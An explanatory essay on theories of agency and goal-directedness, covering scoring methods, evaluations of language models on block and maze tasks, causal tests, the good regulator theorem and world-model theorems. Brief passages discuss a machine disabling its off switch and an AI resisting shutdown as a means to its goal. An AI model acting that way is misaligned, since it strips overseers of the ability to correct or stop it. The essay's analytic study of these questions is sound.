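The hidden variable and the rewards need not exist outside the interpretation. An interpretation can be consistent even if the beliefs it attributes to the machine about its surroundings are completely wrong, just as a person can reason well from false premises. This approach is closer than Dennett's to treating agency as a fact about how a system works, although it still allows several interpretations of the same machine. It is also very demanding, because the updating must follow Bayes' rule exactly, and Biehl and Virgo don't claim that living organisms meet that condition.

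### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to prediction and replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. For a given goal, they build a range of models of behaviour, from aimless to perfectly competent, which assume nothing about the system except how well it does at the goal. They pick the model that best predicts the system's actions and subtract the accuracy of random guessing:

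score = average log-probability of the actions under the best model − average log-probability under random guessing

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model also gives that choice a probability of 0.8. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. (A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident.)

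The score is zero for any goal that the system can't affect, and its maximum rises with the number of decisions and options the system has. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence the system's actions give that it is pursuing the goal. They also prove that if a system's actions affect a distant result only through some nearer state, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer state as towards the distant result. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for its outcome.

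In one experiment, they calculated the score in a small grid with a cliff along one edge as they widened the target from one square to four. The score for the official goal fell as the target grew, because more ways of behaving would succeed. When they searched for the goal that fitted best, the score stayed high, because the best route led to the nearest target squares and the system looked strongly directed towards those squares in particular.

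Unlike Orseau and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal model only with random guessing, not with a mechanical rule, so a mouse that has learned "turn towards the smell" scores as highly as one that plans a route. The score also depends on what the goals are about. If a goal may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that scoring a language model by the text it produces would reveal little.

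### Results with language models

The same score can mix up a weak goal with a lack of skill, because an unskilled system may fail however hard it tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing each model's performance with what its own abilities should allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result expected from full use of its abilities − random result)

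Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choice gives 15 cm on average, and the model's measuring skill should allow 18 cm. If the model achieves 17 cm, its score is two thirds.

The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, which newer models have since overtaken. The models stacked simulated blocks in four tasks. In two of these, they could find the blocks' heights only by taking noisy measurements. To estimate each model's abilities, the researchers also gave it the parts of the tasks separately.

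Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block only once, although it wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and built a poor tower. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash at the top. Telling one of them to "really go for it" helped, but it still did not fully use its abilities.

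Someone taking the intentional stance would therefore have expected better towers than most models built, given the goal in the prompt and the models' known abilities. The models may still have been agents. Everitt and colleagues measured only pursuit of the goal stated in the prompt, and they note that training may have given the models other aims, such as finishing quickly. All the tasks also came from one simple environment.

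In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a more specific departure from the stated goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate grid mazes to reach a target square. Rotating or reflecting the maze did not significantly change its performance, so the goal predicted its moves well across different layouts. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target in every run.

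The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When a maze had two equally short routes, one with a key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The description "it wants to reach the target" doesn't predict these results. We could add a liking for keys or a false belief that keys are always useful, but only after seeing the behaviour.

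Arghal and colleagues also recovered a rough map from the model's internal activity, including the approximate positions of the model and the target. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. A move that looks irrational on the real grid may be sensible on the internal map, which an observer can't see from behaviour alone.

### The broken thermostat

The main objection to this view is that ascribing goals is too easy. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees. We can say that this is its goal and that it never fails. The paper also cites an old result about inferring goals from behaviour. If a system values every outcome at zero, no action would be a mistake, so that "goal" fits any behaviour.

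"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" concludes that nobody can attribute agency to a system without first choosing a frame of reference. This frame specifies where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. On the source of actions, the paper notes that even a causal definition of agents depends on which variables the modeller includes.

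Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar conclusion about MacDermott and colleagues' score. If the maze contains no cheese, they argue, wandering at random is as good a way of seeking cheese as any other. The score is then zero whatever the mouse does. This seems less damaging than they suggest, because a maze without cheese gives no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese, so a measure of evidence should be zero there. Their question about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that reaches the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and its route may fit all three equally well.

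One reply is to penalise complicated goals. This works well against the goals that McGregor and colleagues construct, because "do exactly this or lose everything" has to specify the right action for every situation and so is as long as the behaviour it explains. But the penalty alone doesn't rule out the broken thermostat's supposed goal, which is very short. That goal fails because "it always outputs 20" is just as short and predicts just as much. An agent description of the lectern fails for the same reason. An agent description therefore needs to be simple and to do better than the best device description, as Orseau and colleagues require.

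Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that we can't work out what an imperfect agent wants just by choosing the simplest explanation of its behaviour. We can explain the same behaviour as the competent pursuit of one goal or the perfectly incompetent pursuit of its opposite, and the two explanations are about equally simple. To choose between them, we have to assume something about how competent the agent is.

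The other reply is to accept that whether a system is an agent depends on the observer. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, a set of notes on an essay by the AI researcher of that name, describes a householder who understands a thermostat best by its goal and a technician who needs to know its mechanism to repair it; the two do not disagree. Orseau and colleagues also accept that the answer depends on the observer, and call their probability subjective. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive power could be a way to choose between frames.

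This second reply is convincing if we want to predict a system. A car's speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but it isn't a matter of opinion once we choose the frame. The reply is less helpful if we want to know whether a system is dangerous. Whether a machine will disable its off switch doesn't depend on how an observer describes it, so a warning based on agency has to specify the behaviour that the agent description predicts.

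### Verdicts on the four test cases

The thermostat is a borderline case. According to Orseau and colleagues, Dennett considers it the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. They explain this by noting that "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. McCarthy's version can also explain why the thermostat leaves the heating off when there is a warm lamp beside the sensor, since the thermostat falsely believes that the room is warm. But "it heats when the sensor reads low" gives the same prediction more simply.

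The ball is a device. If we say that it wants to reach the valley floor, we still can't tell how fast it will roll or which way it will bounce, and we might wrongly expect it to find a way round a barrier. Newton's laws predict its path, including that it will get stuck at the barrier.

Whether it helps to describe natural selection as an agent depends on what we want to predict. A biologist can often guess the shape of a wing by asking what it is for, without studying its genetics. Guesses about how selection will produce a result are less reliable. Some biologists, for example, expected it to lead to restrained breeding and were wrong.

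For the Outcome Pump, an agent description adds no correct prediction to those of the reset rule. We can certainly write the rule in an agent's terms. If U(x) = ln(1 − r(x)) is how much the Pump "values" outcome x, its formula becomes

P(x) = p(x) × e^U(x) ÷ S

MacDermott and colleagues' models of imperfect agents also weight each option by an exponential of its value. This is the same formula with its terms renamed, so it gives the same odds.

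An agent description that adds new predictions is likely to be wrong. If the Pump wants as much money as possible, we should expect $100 from the money machine, but the reset rule still makes $10 a hundred times as likely. If the Pump is cunning, we might expect it to remember that the user ruled out an explosion and to plan around the next clause. But the reset rule carries nothing over from one request to the next, and the mother's fall from the window depends only on the patched request and on what might have happened anyway.

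A bystander who can't compute the odds could still use the stance. If told that the Pump "wants" the woman away from the building, the bystander could reasonably predict that she will end up outside, but would have no way of telling whether she will be alive.

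## The view that agency is a fact about how a system works

Many philosophers and scientists think that the difference between agents and systems that only look like agents lies in the systems themselves, regardless of how an observer finds it useful to describe them. They disagree about what the difference is.

### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to make purpose a respectable scientific idea. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

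Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour active when the object itself supplies the energy, and passive when the energy comes from outside, as it does for a thrown stone or a soaring bird. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", as when a torpedo seeks its target. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense, even though somebody made the clock for a purpose, because its hands don't move towards a particular final position.

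The phrase "may be interpreted" seems to leave purpose up to the observer, and Rosenblueth and his co-authors admitted that the definition was vague. They had a stricter term, "teleological", for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which an object's distance from its goal determines what it does next in a way that reduces that distance. A machine that keeps turning towards a moving light uses negative feedback. A snake striking at a frog does not, because the strike is too fast for any signal from the frog to alter it. They also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback, which is true of the snake only if the glimpse of the frog that aimed the strike counts as feedback. An experimenter could tell the machine's kind of behaviour from the snake's by moving the target halfway through.

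Feedback also explains how some purposeful behaviour fails. If the light-following machine turns too far each time, it swings more and more widely and misses. People with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, have a similar problem when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings further as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. We wouldn't predict this just from knowing that the person wants a drink.

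Yet Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately considered only an object's inputs and outputs, not what was inside it, so that they could analyse a missile and a cat in the same way.

### The compass needle

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that these definitions admit too much. Because they count any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, he pointed out, a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. He also cited a compass needle, which swings back towards north after somebody pushes it aside.

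Replying to Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener conceded that it was desirable to call the needle's motion purposeful, with north as the goal, even though they classed it as passive. This weakens their position, because if the needle has a purpose, it is hard to see why a ball rolling into a valley doesn't.

Ernst von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, thinks the needle is a misleading example because the magnetic field alone determines where it settles. A feedback device contains a reference value, such as a thermostat's setting, and acts on the difference between that value and what it senses. The goal is therefore already present inside the device.

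This defence is better than Rosenblueth and Wiener's, but it depends on looking inside the object, which makes purpose a fact about how the object works.

Taylor explained purpose by desire and belief, using both words broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold, even if he had never thought about it. According to *The Things We Do*, Rosenblueth and Wiener asked how our analysis of a car chasing a man would change if a mechanism were steering it instead of a driver.

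### Real and as-if intentionality

The philosopher John Searle thought that the driver and the mechanism differ completely. The driver has intentionality, which means having mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that are about something. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle compares a thirsty person with a thirsty lawn. The person literally wants a drink, while the lawn only behaves in some ways as if it wanted one, which Searle calls as-if intentionality. Words are a third case, because a French sentence about thirst really is about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way.

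Searle argued that if we give up this distinction, everything has a mind. Water running downhill, for example, would be trying to reach the bottom and cleverly finding the easiest route. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he had already attacked McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs. He wrote that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that attributes beliefs to both fails as a theory of the mind.

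In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) make a related complaint about the intentional stance, that predicting what a system will do does not identify the mechanism that produces its behaviour. They list four levels of agency: having a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and determining one's own acts. They try to show how a physical system could have the last of these, which is what philosophers who write about moral responsibility usually mean by agency.

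Normally a high-level description of a system can't change unless the system's physical state changes, just as the average height of a crowd can't change unless somebody grows, joins or leaves. Ohmura and colleagues imagine several such descriptions, plus a sequence that determines which of them are combined. They argue that the physical state doesn't fix this sequence, which can therefore follow its own laws and affect the physical level. It isn't obvious that a real machine could work this way, because it would have to store the sequence in some physical part.

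Searle's distinction may well matter for whether we can blame a system or wrong it, but it doesn't help us predict what the system will do. If two cars respond identically in every situation, we should expect the same behaviour from both, even if only one has a driver with real intentions.

### The bottle cap

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan worried that people might unknowingly train a neural network that carries out its own optimisation. He hoped for a definition of an optimiser that someone could apply to a program before running it. The intentional stance doesn't provide one, because a person who has the source code can compute what the program will do without mentioning goals.

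Other definitions, including Yudkowsky's, compared how well a target is met with how well it would be met if the system were absent or acting randomly. By that standard, a bottle cap optimises for keeping water in the bottle, because the water would spill or evaporate if the cap were missing or had a hole in it. Filan thought this conclusion was wrong, because the cap is a rigid object and it was the designer who wanted the water to stay in. Flint later answered that the cap doesn't bring back water that has escaped.

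Filan admitted that the cap wasn't a decisive counterexample, because we can describe it more simply as a rigid object than as an optimiser. So he added a second example, his liver, which is too complicated to describe that simply. If it stopped working, he would soon be earning nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would make him much richer. But it would be odd to say that his liver is maximising his bank balance.

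He concluded that a definition should refer to the algorithm inside the system, though he didn't have one to offer. His example was gradient ascent, a method that repeatedly adjusts numbers in whichever direction raises a score. The procedure itself shows that each step is meant to improve the result. The cap and the liver suggest that history matters too. The cap is so useful because someone designed it, and the liver because natural selection shaped it, so neither object has to optimise for anything itself.

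### Adapting to consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. The paper introduces this causal test with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe as well as any cap. The rock would be the same size even if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

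They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with a probability of 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left with a probability of 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting it are

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3

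If an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, these two figures swap. A mouse that learns of the change over repeated trials will start going left. A change made in a single trial is not a fair test because the mouse has no chance to learn.

Further experiments can test what the mouse wants. If the experimenter gives out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, and the mouse stops adjusting to changes in the ice, then it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. The experimenter should also check that the mouse stops adapting when its choice has no effect on where it goes. If it kept adapting, something other than the consequences of its choice would be causing it to do so.

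Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into an algorithm that identifies which parts of a system are decisions and which are goals. They prove that it gives the right answer under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available action and that nothing except a decision adapts to its consequences.

A thermostat fails the test because, if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, it will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about AI systems trained by reward. The training process would produce a different policy if actions had different effects, but the finished policy usually can't adapt because training has stopped.

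They regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. It also means that whether something counts as an agent depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If we include the designer, even a bottle cap becomes part of an agent, because the designer would have made a wider cap for a wider bottle. The rock still doesn't count as an agent, which is the correct result.

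Ohmura and colleagues count this among the approaches that describe agents from the outside. That is fair, because the test doesn't examine how the system works inside, and a table listing the best move for every arrangement of ice and cheese could pass it. But once we have chosen the boundary and the variables, the result doesn't depend on which description we find convenient.

### The causal test and the Outcome Pump

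The Outcome Pump's reset rule fails the test for the same reason the thermostat does. Suppose a fault reverses the wiring, so that time resets when the Pump signals "continue" and continues when it signals "reset". A Pump set to produce heads will still signal "reset" when the coin lands tails and "continue" when it lands heads, so time will continue after tails and reset after heads, and the user will always end up with tails.

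But the events that the Pump selects do adapt. Imagine that the mother in the burning building picks one of two doors at random. The left door gets her outside 90% of the time and the right door 10% of the time. If the Pump resets every future in which she is still inside, the chance that she takes the left door is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If a wall had collapsed and the two doors had swapped their chances, she would take the right door 90% of the time, even though the reset rule would be the same. If both doors were equally good, the Pump wouldn't affect her choice. Her choice responds to its consequences, and only when it has some, as a decision does in the mouse experiment.

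We can also work out the target. If the Pump's scanners gave random readings wherever the mother went, her choice would no longer depend on where the doors led. So the target is the scanners' reading, and her position matters only because it affects the reading.

Strangely, the decision doesn't seem to belong to her. By the same reasoning, the gas main, the window and the crumbling walls make decisions too, because the Pump makes what each of them does depend on what would follow. If there is an agent here, it is the Pump together with everything around it, not the device in the user's hand.

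The proof in *Discovering Agents* doesn't settle the case, because it assumes that agents always choose the best option, and the mother still takes the worse door 10% of the time. It also assumes that ordinary events don't adapt to their consequences, but the Pump is designed to make them adapt. Still, Kenton and colleagues say that their definition closely matches a suggestion by Scott Garrabrant, another AI safety researcher, that agents are ways for the future to influence the past. An ordinary agent does this through a model of the future, while the Pump has no model and uses its time machine to respond to the actual future.

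### Goals that serve the system itself

On the biological account, a system has a goal of its own only if pursuing that goal helps keep the system in existence. A mammal that can't keep warm will die, but a thermostat isn't harmed if the room stays cold, so on this account only the mammal has a goal of its own.

*A Matter of Time* gives a recent version of this account. A thermostat gets its purpose from a designer or user. In a cell, enzymes and membranes control the chemical reactions that keep the cell going, and the cell uses those reactions to rebuild them as they wear out. Each part therefore has a purpose in maintaining the cell that maintains it. This may also explain what a candle flame lacks. It melts the wax that feeds it, but it doesn't build parts that then control the burning.

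The paper distinguishes four conditions that people often confuse. A system is autonomous if it rebuilds the parts that keep it going, and goal-directed if it tends to keep itself viable. It is an agent only if it also anticipates what might happen and adjusts how it deals with its surroundings accordingly. Open-ended systems can also change what counts as staying viable. The paper treats having an internal purpose as one piece of evidence among several, and doesn't claim that this alone separates every organism from every possible machine. This position is more cautious than the view that only self-maintaining systems can have goals.

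Bedau's looser criterion is that the behaviour must benefit something with interests of its own. A plant and the whirlpool in a draining bath both need a constant supply of water, but the water benefits only the plant, because nothing is good or bad for a whirlpool. The beneficiary doesn't have to be the system itself. The governor that regulates a steam engine counts as goal-directed because it benefits the people using the engine, and a thermostat would presumably count for the same reason.

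He also imagines a creature that keeps its balance using a marble in a bowl inside its body. The marble is now part of a goal-directed system, although it moves exactly as it would in a bowl on a table. So his criterion doesn't help us predict where the marble will roll.

### Rules that change with experience

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) look for a necessary condition for agency that could apply equally to living cells and computers. They reject the idea that agency is relative to an observer, because agency would then not be an objective feature of the system. They also distrust behaviour as evidence of agency, since even the best poker player can lose with bad cards.

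Kagan and colleagues sort systems into three classes by how they turn inputs into outputs. A Class I system has no memory and only scales or shifts its input, so anyone who knew the rule could work back from the output to the input, apart from some noise. A Class II system can transform its input more thoroughly and may have a memory, but its rule is fixed. In a Class III system, the rule changes as a result of what the system has done. They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't enough.

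One of their possible examples of Class II is a form of blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond to things in front of them without being aware of seeing them. Such people also report no sense of agency over the response. (This refers to one pathway in the brain, as the people themselves obviously learn.)

Their treatment of thermostats is confusing. They put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, but engineers use "bang-bang" to mean control that switches fully on or fully off. An on/off thermostat also doesn't fit Class I, because you can't tell from "heating on" whether the room is at 12 degrees or 17. The mistake doesn't affect their conclusion, since neither class can contain an agent.

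A change in how a device responds is weak evidence of agency by itself. A spring responds differently as it loses stiffness with use, but it isn't adapting to anything. The causal test also requires the change to depend on the results of the device's actions.

### Where the criteria disagree

The criteria give the following results for the four test cases. Several of the results require some interpretation, especially those for natural selection and the Pump.

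| Criterion | Thermostat | Ball in a valley | Natural selection | Outcome Pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects its course by negative feedback | Yes | No | Doubtful | No |
| Adapts if its actions have different effects | Only with its designers | No | Yes, over generations | Only with the events it selects |
| Serves its own continued existence | No | No | No | No |
| Changes its own rule through experience | No | No | Arguably | No |

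The ball fails every test, although it would pass the first if we treated it as Rosenblueth and Wiener treated the compass needle. The slope under it determines which way it rolls, and digging a deeper valley beyond the next ridge would not change its path.

Natural selection has no fixed end state from which to measure an error, so it probably doesn't work by negative feedback. But it does well on the causal test. If the snow disappears from a region, white coats that used to hide animals will expose them, and over many generations the animals may become darker. If coat colour didn't affect survival or breeding, selection wouldn't favour darker coats. Selection can even change how it works, because mutation rates evolve too. On the biological account, however, the goals belong to the organisms. Selection isn't a body that maintains itself, and it continues even in a species that is dying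 out.

The Pump doesn't correct anything while events are unfolding, since it only keeps or discards whole runs.

These disagreements don't always lead to different predictions. Everyone should expect a thermostat connected to a cooler instead of a heater to chill a cold room. Whether we call it an agent depends on whether we count its designers as part of the system, which matters in practice only if they are still around to fix it. Similarly, a trained AI system's policy may adapt if training continues after its actions begin to have different effects, but if training has ended, the old policy will probably stay in place, even if it now does harm.

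The Pump fits a more important prediction that the biological account might seem to make, which is that only self-maintaining systems will protect themselves. Its reset rule doesn't favour futures in which the Pump survives, and a future in which it breaks escapes the reset altogether. But we can't generalise from the Pump to other devices. Kenton and colleagues cite the argument that an artificial agent may preserve itself as a means to some other goal, since it usually can't achieve that goal once somebody has switched it off. Such a machine might resist being switched off even if it had no stake, in the biological sense, in its own survival.

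## Whether reliable success requires a model and a search

The Outcome Pump contains no information about fires or staircases, yet it can get the mother out of the building because it has a time machine. A rescue robot has no time machine, so to get people out of many different buildings, it would presumably have to predict what would happen if it opened a door or broke a window, and compare several plans before acting on one. If every real device that succeeds at varied tasks has to work like this, we have a strong reason to model such devices as intelligent, because they would contain something like beliefs and deliberation.

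Some researchers doubt that reliable success requires a model and a search. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, since a robot that keeps sensing its surroundings doesn't need to store a description of them. Theorists have proved much more about when success requires a model than about when it requires a search.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed to have proved that anything that controls a system well, from an airport control tower to a brain, must be a model of that system. Engineers had previously regarded building a model as optional.

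In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system is in some state, a regulator responds to it, and the state and response together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if it makes the outcome vary as little as possible. They measure this variation by entropy, the sum of p × log2(1/p) over all outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

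*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states. In two of them, the regulator always produces outcome A. In the third, it tosses a coin between a response that leads to A and one that leads to C. Outcome A therefore occurs five times in six and C once in six, so the entropy is

5/6 × log2(6/5) + 1/6 × log2(6) = 0.65 bits

If the regulator stops using the coin and always chooses the response that leads to A, the entropy falls to zero. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers the entropy, so the best regulators never mix responses that lead to different outcomes from the same state. They might still mix responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity and consider only the simplest of the best regulators. These follow a rule with exactly one response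 for each state, and Conant and Ashby call this rule a model.

The result is much weaker than the slogan. The rule could give the same response to every state, and then we could learn nothing about the system by watching the regulator. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the state, although *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes a version without that assumption. Uniform outcomes needn't be good either, since a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F (177°C) produces outcomes with entropy close to zero. Conant and Ashby admitted that an equally successful regulator might not be a model if it was more complicated than necessary.

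They also gave a better reason to want prediction than the theorem provides. A regulator that responds only to errors can't act until an error has occurred. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heat only after the room has cooled. But when a cow stands in a stream of icy air, its skin senses the cold and its body produces more heat before its blood has cooled.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that covers every successful regulator. They call a device a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, the device and its surroundings stay within an acceptable range forever. Given a set of combined states that the two never leave, we can list the states of the surroundings that occur in that set with each internal state of the device. We can then treat each list as what the device believes when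 it is in that internal state. As inputs arrive, these beliefs change in a way that a careful reasoner could accept.

An observer supplies a device's beliefs, and they may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer has to start by building a model.

A regulator needs a model more when it doesn't know in advance what it will have to do. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, showed this by reworking the theorem so that information arrives in two stages. For example, a scout might inspect a burning building and have to write a note before learning whether the crew's job is to rescue the occupants, save the paintings or contain the fire. If the possible jobs are varied enough, the shortest note that always allows the best decision has to record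 how likely each state of the building is, given what the scout saw. If the crew only ever had one job, the scout might just write an instruction such as "use the back stairs".

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a stronger link between varied goals and models. Their agent lives in an environment with a finite number of states, all of them visible to it. It has at least two actions, it can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. A world model, in this theorem, is an estimate of those probabilities. (Researchers often use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it can also refer to video generators and learned simulators.)

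The agent receives a goal and follows a fixed rule for choosing actions. A goal may be a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues call δ the failure rate.

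The choices of an agent this capable reveal the probabilities. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens 70% of the time. With its first move, the robot must choose whether to win if the door opens at most r times in ten pushes or if it opens more than r times. When r is 6, the best choice is "more than six", which has a 65% chance. When r is 7, the best choice is "at most seven", which has a 62% chance. If the robot always makes the best choice, we can infer from where it switches that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time, without pushing the door ourselves or looking inside the robot. With a hundred pushes, the range would narrow to about one percentage point.

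Richens and colleagues do the same for every combination of state, action and result. If P is the true probability, the error in the recovered one is at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.007 at depth 10,000. Even an agent with a failure rate of 90% reveals a good deal if it can pursue long goals, because it must still make the better choice whenever that choice is more than ten times as likely to succeed as the other. Over thousands of pushes, most values of r make one choice more than ten times as likely to succeed as the other.

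They also tested the method in a small simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents mastered deeper goals.

The agent may still be ignorant of rare events. If an explosion has a probability of one in a thousand, then at depth 100 and a failure rate of 10% the permitted error is nearly five in a thousand, so the agent could treat the explosion as impossible. An agent that only has to hit a target with its next action needs to know even less. It must know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely that is, and Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot derive useful limits on the probabilities from its choices.

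The theorem doesn't apply to a system with one narrow goal. The method works by setting many different goals and observing where the system's choices switch, and a thermostat can't be made to bet on how often the room will warm up. A thermostat or a heat-seeking missile might contain a model, but its success at a single task doesn't prove that it does.

### Extensions and objections from 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later relaxed several of these assumptions. It extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and see only part of their environment, though the proof requires a failure rate below one half for agents that choose at random. The paper also requires competence at far fewer goals, since offering the agent two alternatives at a time is enough.

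*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average. Suppose one bet wins 70% of the time and another wins 30% of the time, and the agent picks the worse one with probability w. It then wins 0.7 − 0.4w of the time. If it wins at least 90% as often as it could, w is at most 0.175, so even an agent that chooses at random has to know which bet is better.

Nayebi also shows when an agent needs a memory. If two situations look the same now but call for clearly different bets because of what happened earlier, an agent that bets well in both must have kept some record of the difference. But Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between situations that its goals never test.

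Coping with changed surroundings takes more knowledge than coping with new goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes an earlier result by Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed that an agent that performs well across many kinds of interference with its environment must have learned roughly what causes what. A robot that only faces new goals in one building might not need to know whether the alarm triggers the sprinklers or the reverse, as long as it can predict both. If somebody might disconnect the alarm, the robot would need to know which one triggers the other.

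Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is competent at every goal. They prove that any agent that chooses actions using only the current state and the goal, and falls short of the best, will do arbitrarily badly at some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can multiply, so an agent that is 99% as good as the best at each step could have less than a hundredth of the best agent's chance of success after 500 steps (0.99^500 is about 0.007).

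Lu and colleagues therefore require competence only at goals that depend on one particular transition, and show that this is enough to recover its probability. An agent that shops online, for example, could model the login page and the checkout well and everything else badly. However, their method needs the true probability as an input, to check whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. It can therefore confirm that an agent knows a transition somebody already understands, but we can't use it to discover how the transition works.

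The objection concerns how much of the world an agent must model. It does not refute the main conclusion, that a device which can handle many long tasks will have at least a patchy model of whatever those tasks depend on.

### Lookup tables and the agent-structure problem

These results all link an agent's performance to the information it contains, but none of them shows that the agent searches. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the agent has a world model, not that it uses the model to plan. An enormous table listing a good action for every goal and every history would satisfy their theorem.

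The philosopher Ned Block described a machine of this kind in 1981. Its programmers list every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. It could pass as an intelligent person for the whole hour, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

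Nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge types 1,000 characters in total, and only two characters would make sense at each point, the table needs replies to 2^1000 sequences, about 10^301. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. This doesn't damage Block's argument, because a machine only has to be conceivable to test a definition of intelligence. But it does matter if we want to know how a real device works inside.

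The agent-structure problem is whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, which usually means a world model, a goal, and a search for actions that the model predicts will achieve the goal. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* credits the question to Scott Garrabrant and adds that the answer depends on conditions nobody has yet specified.

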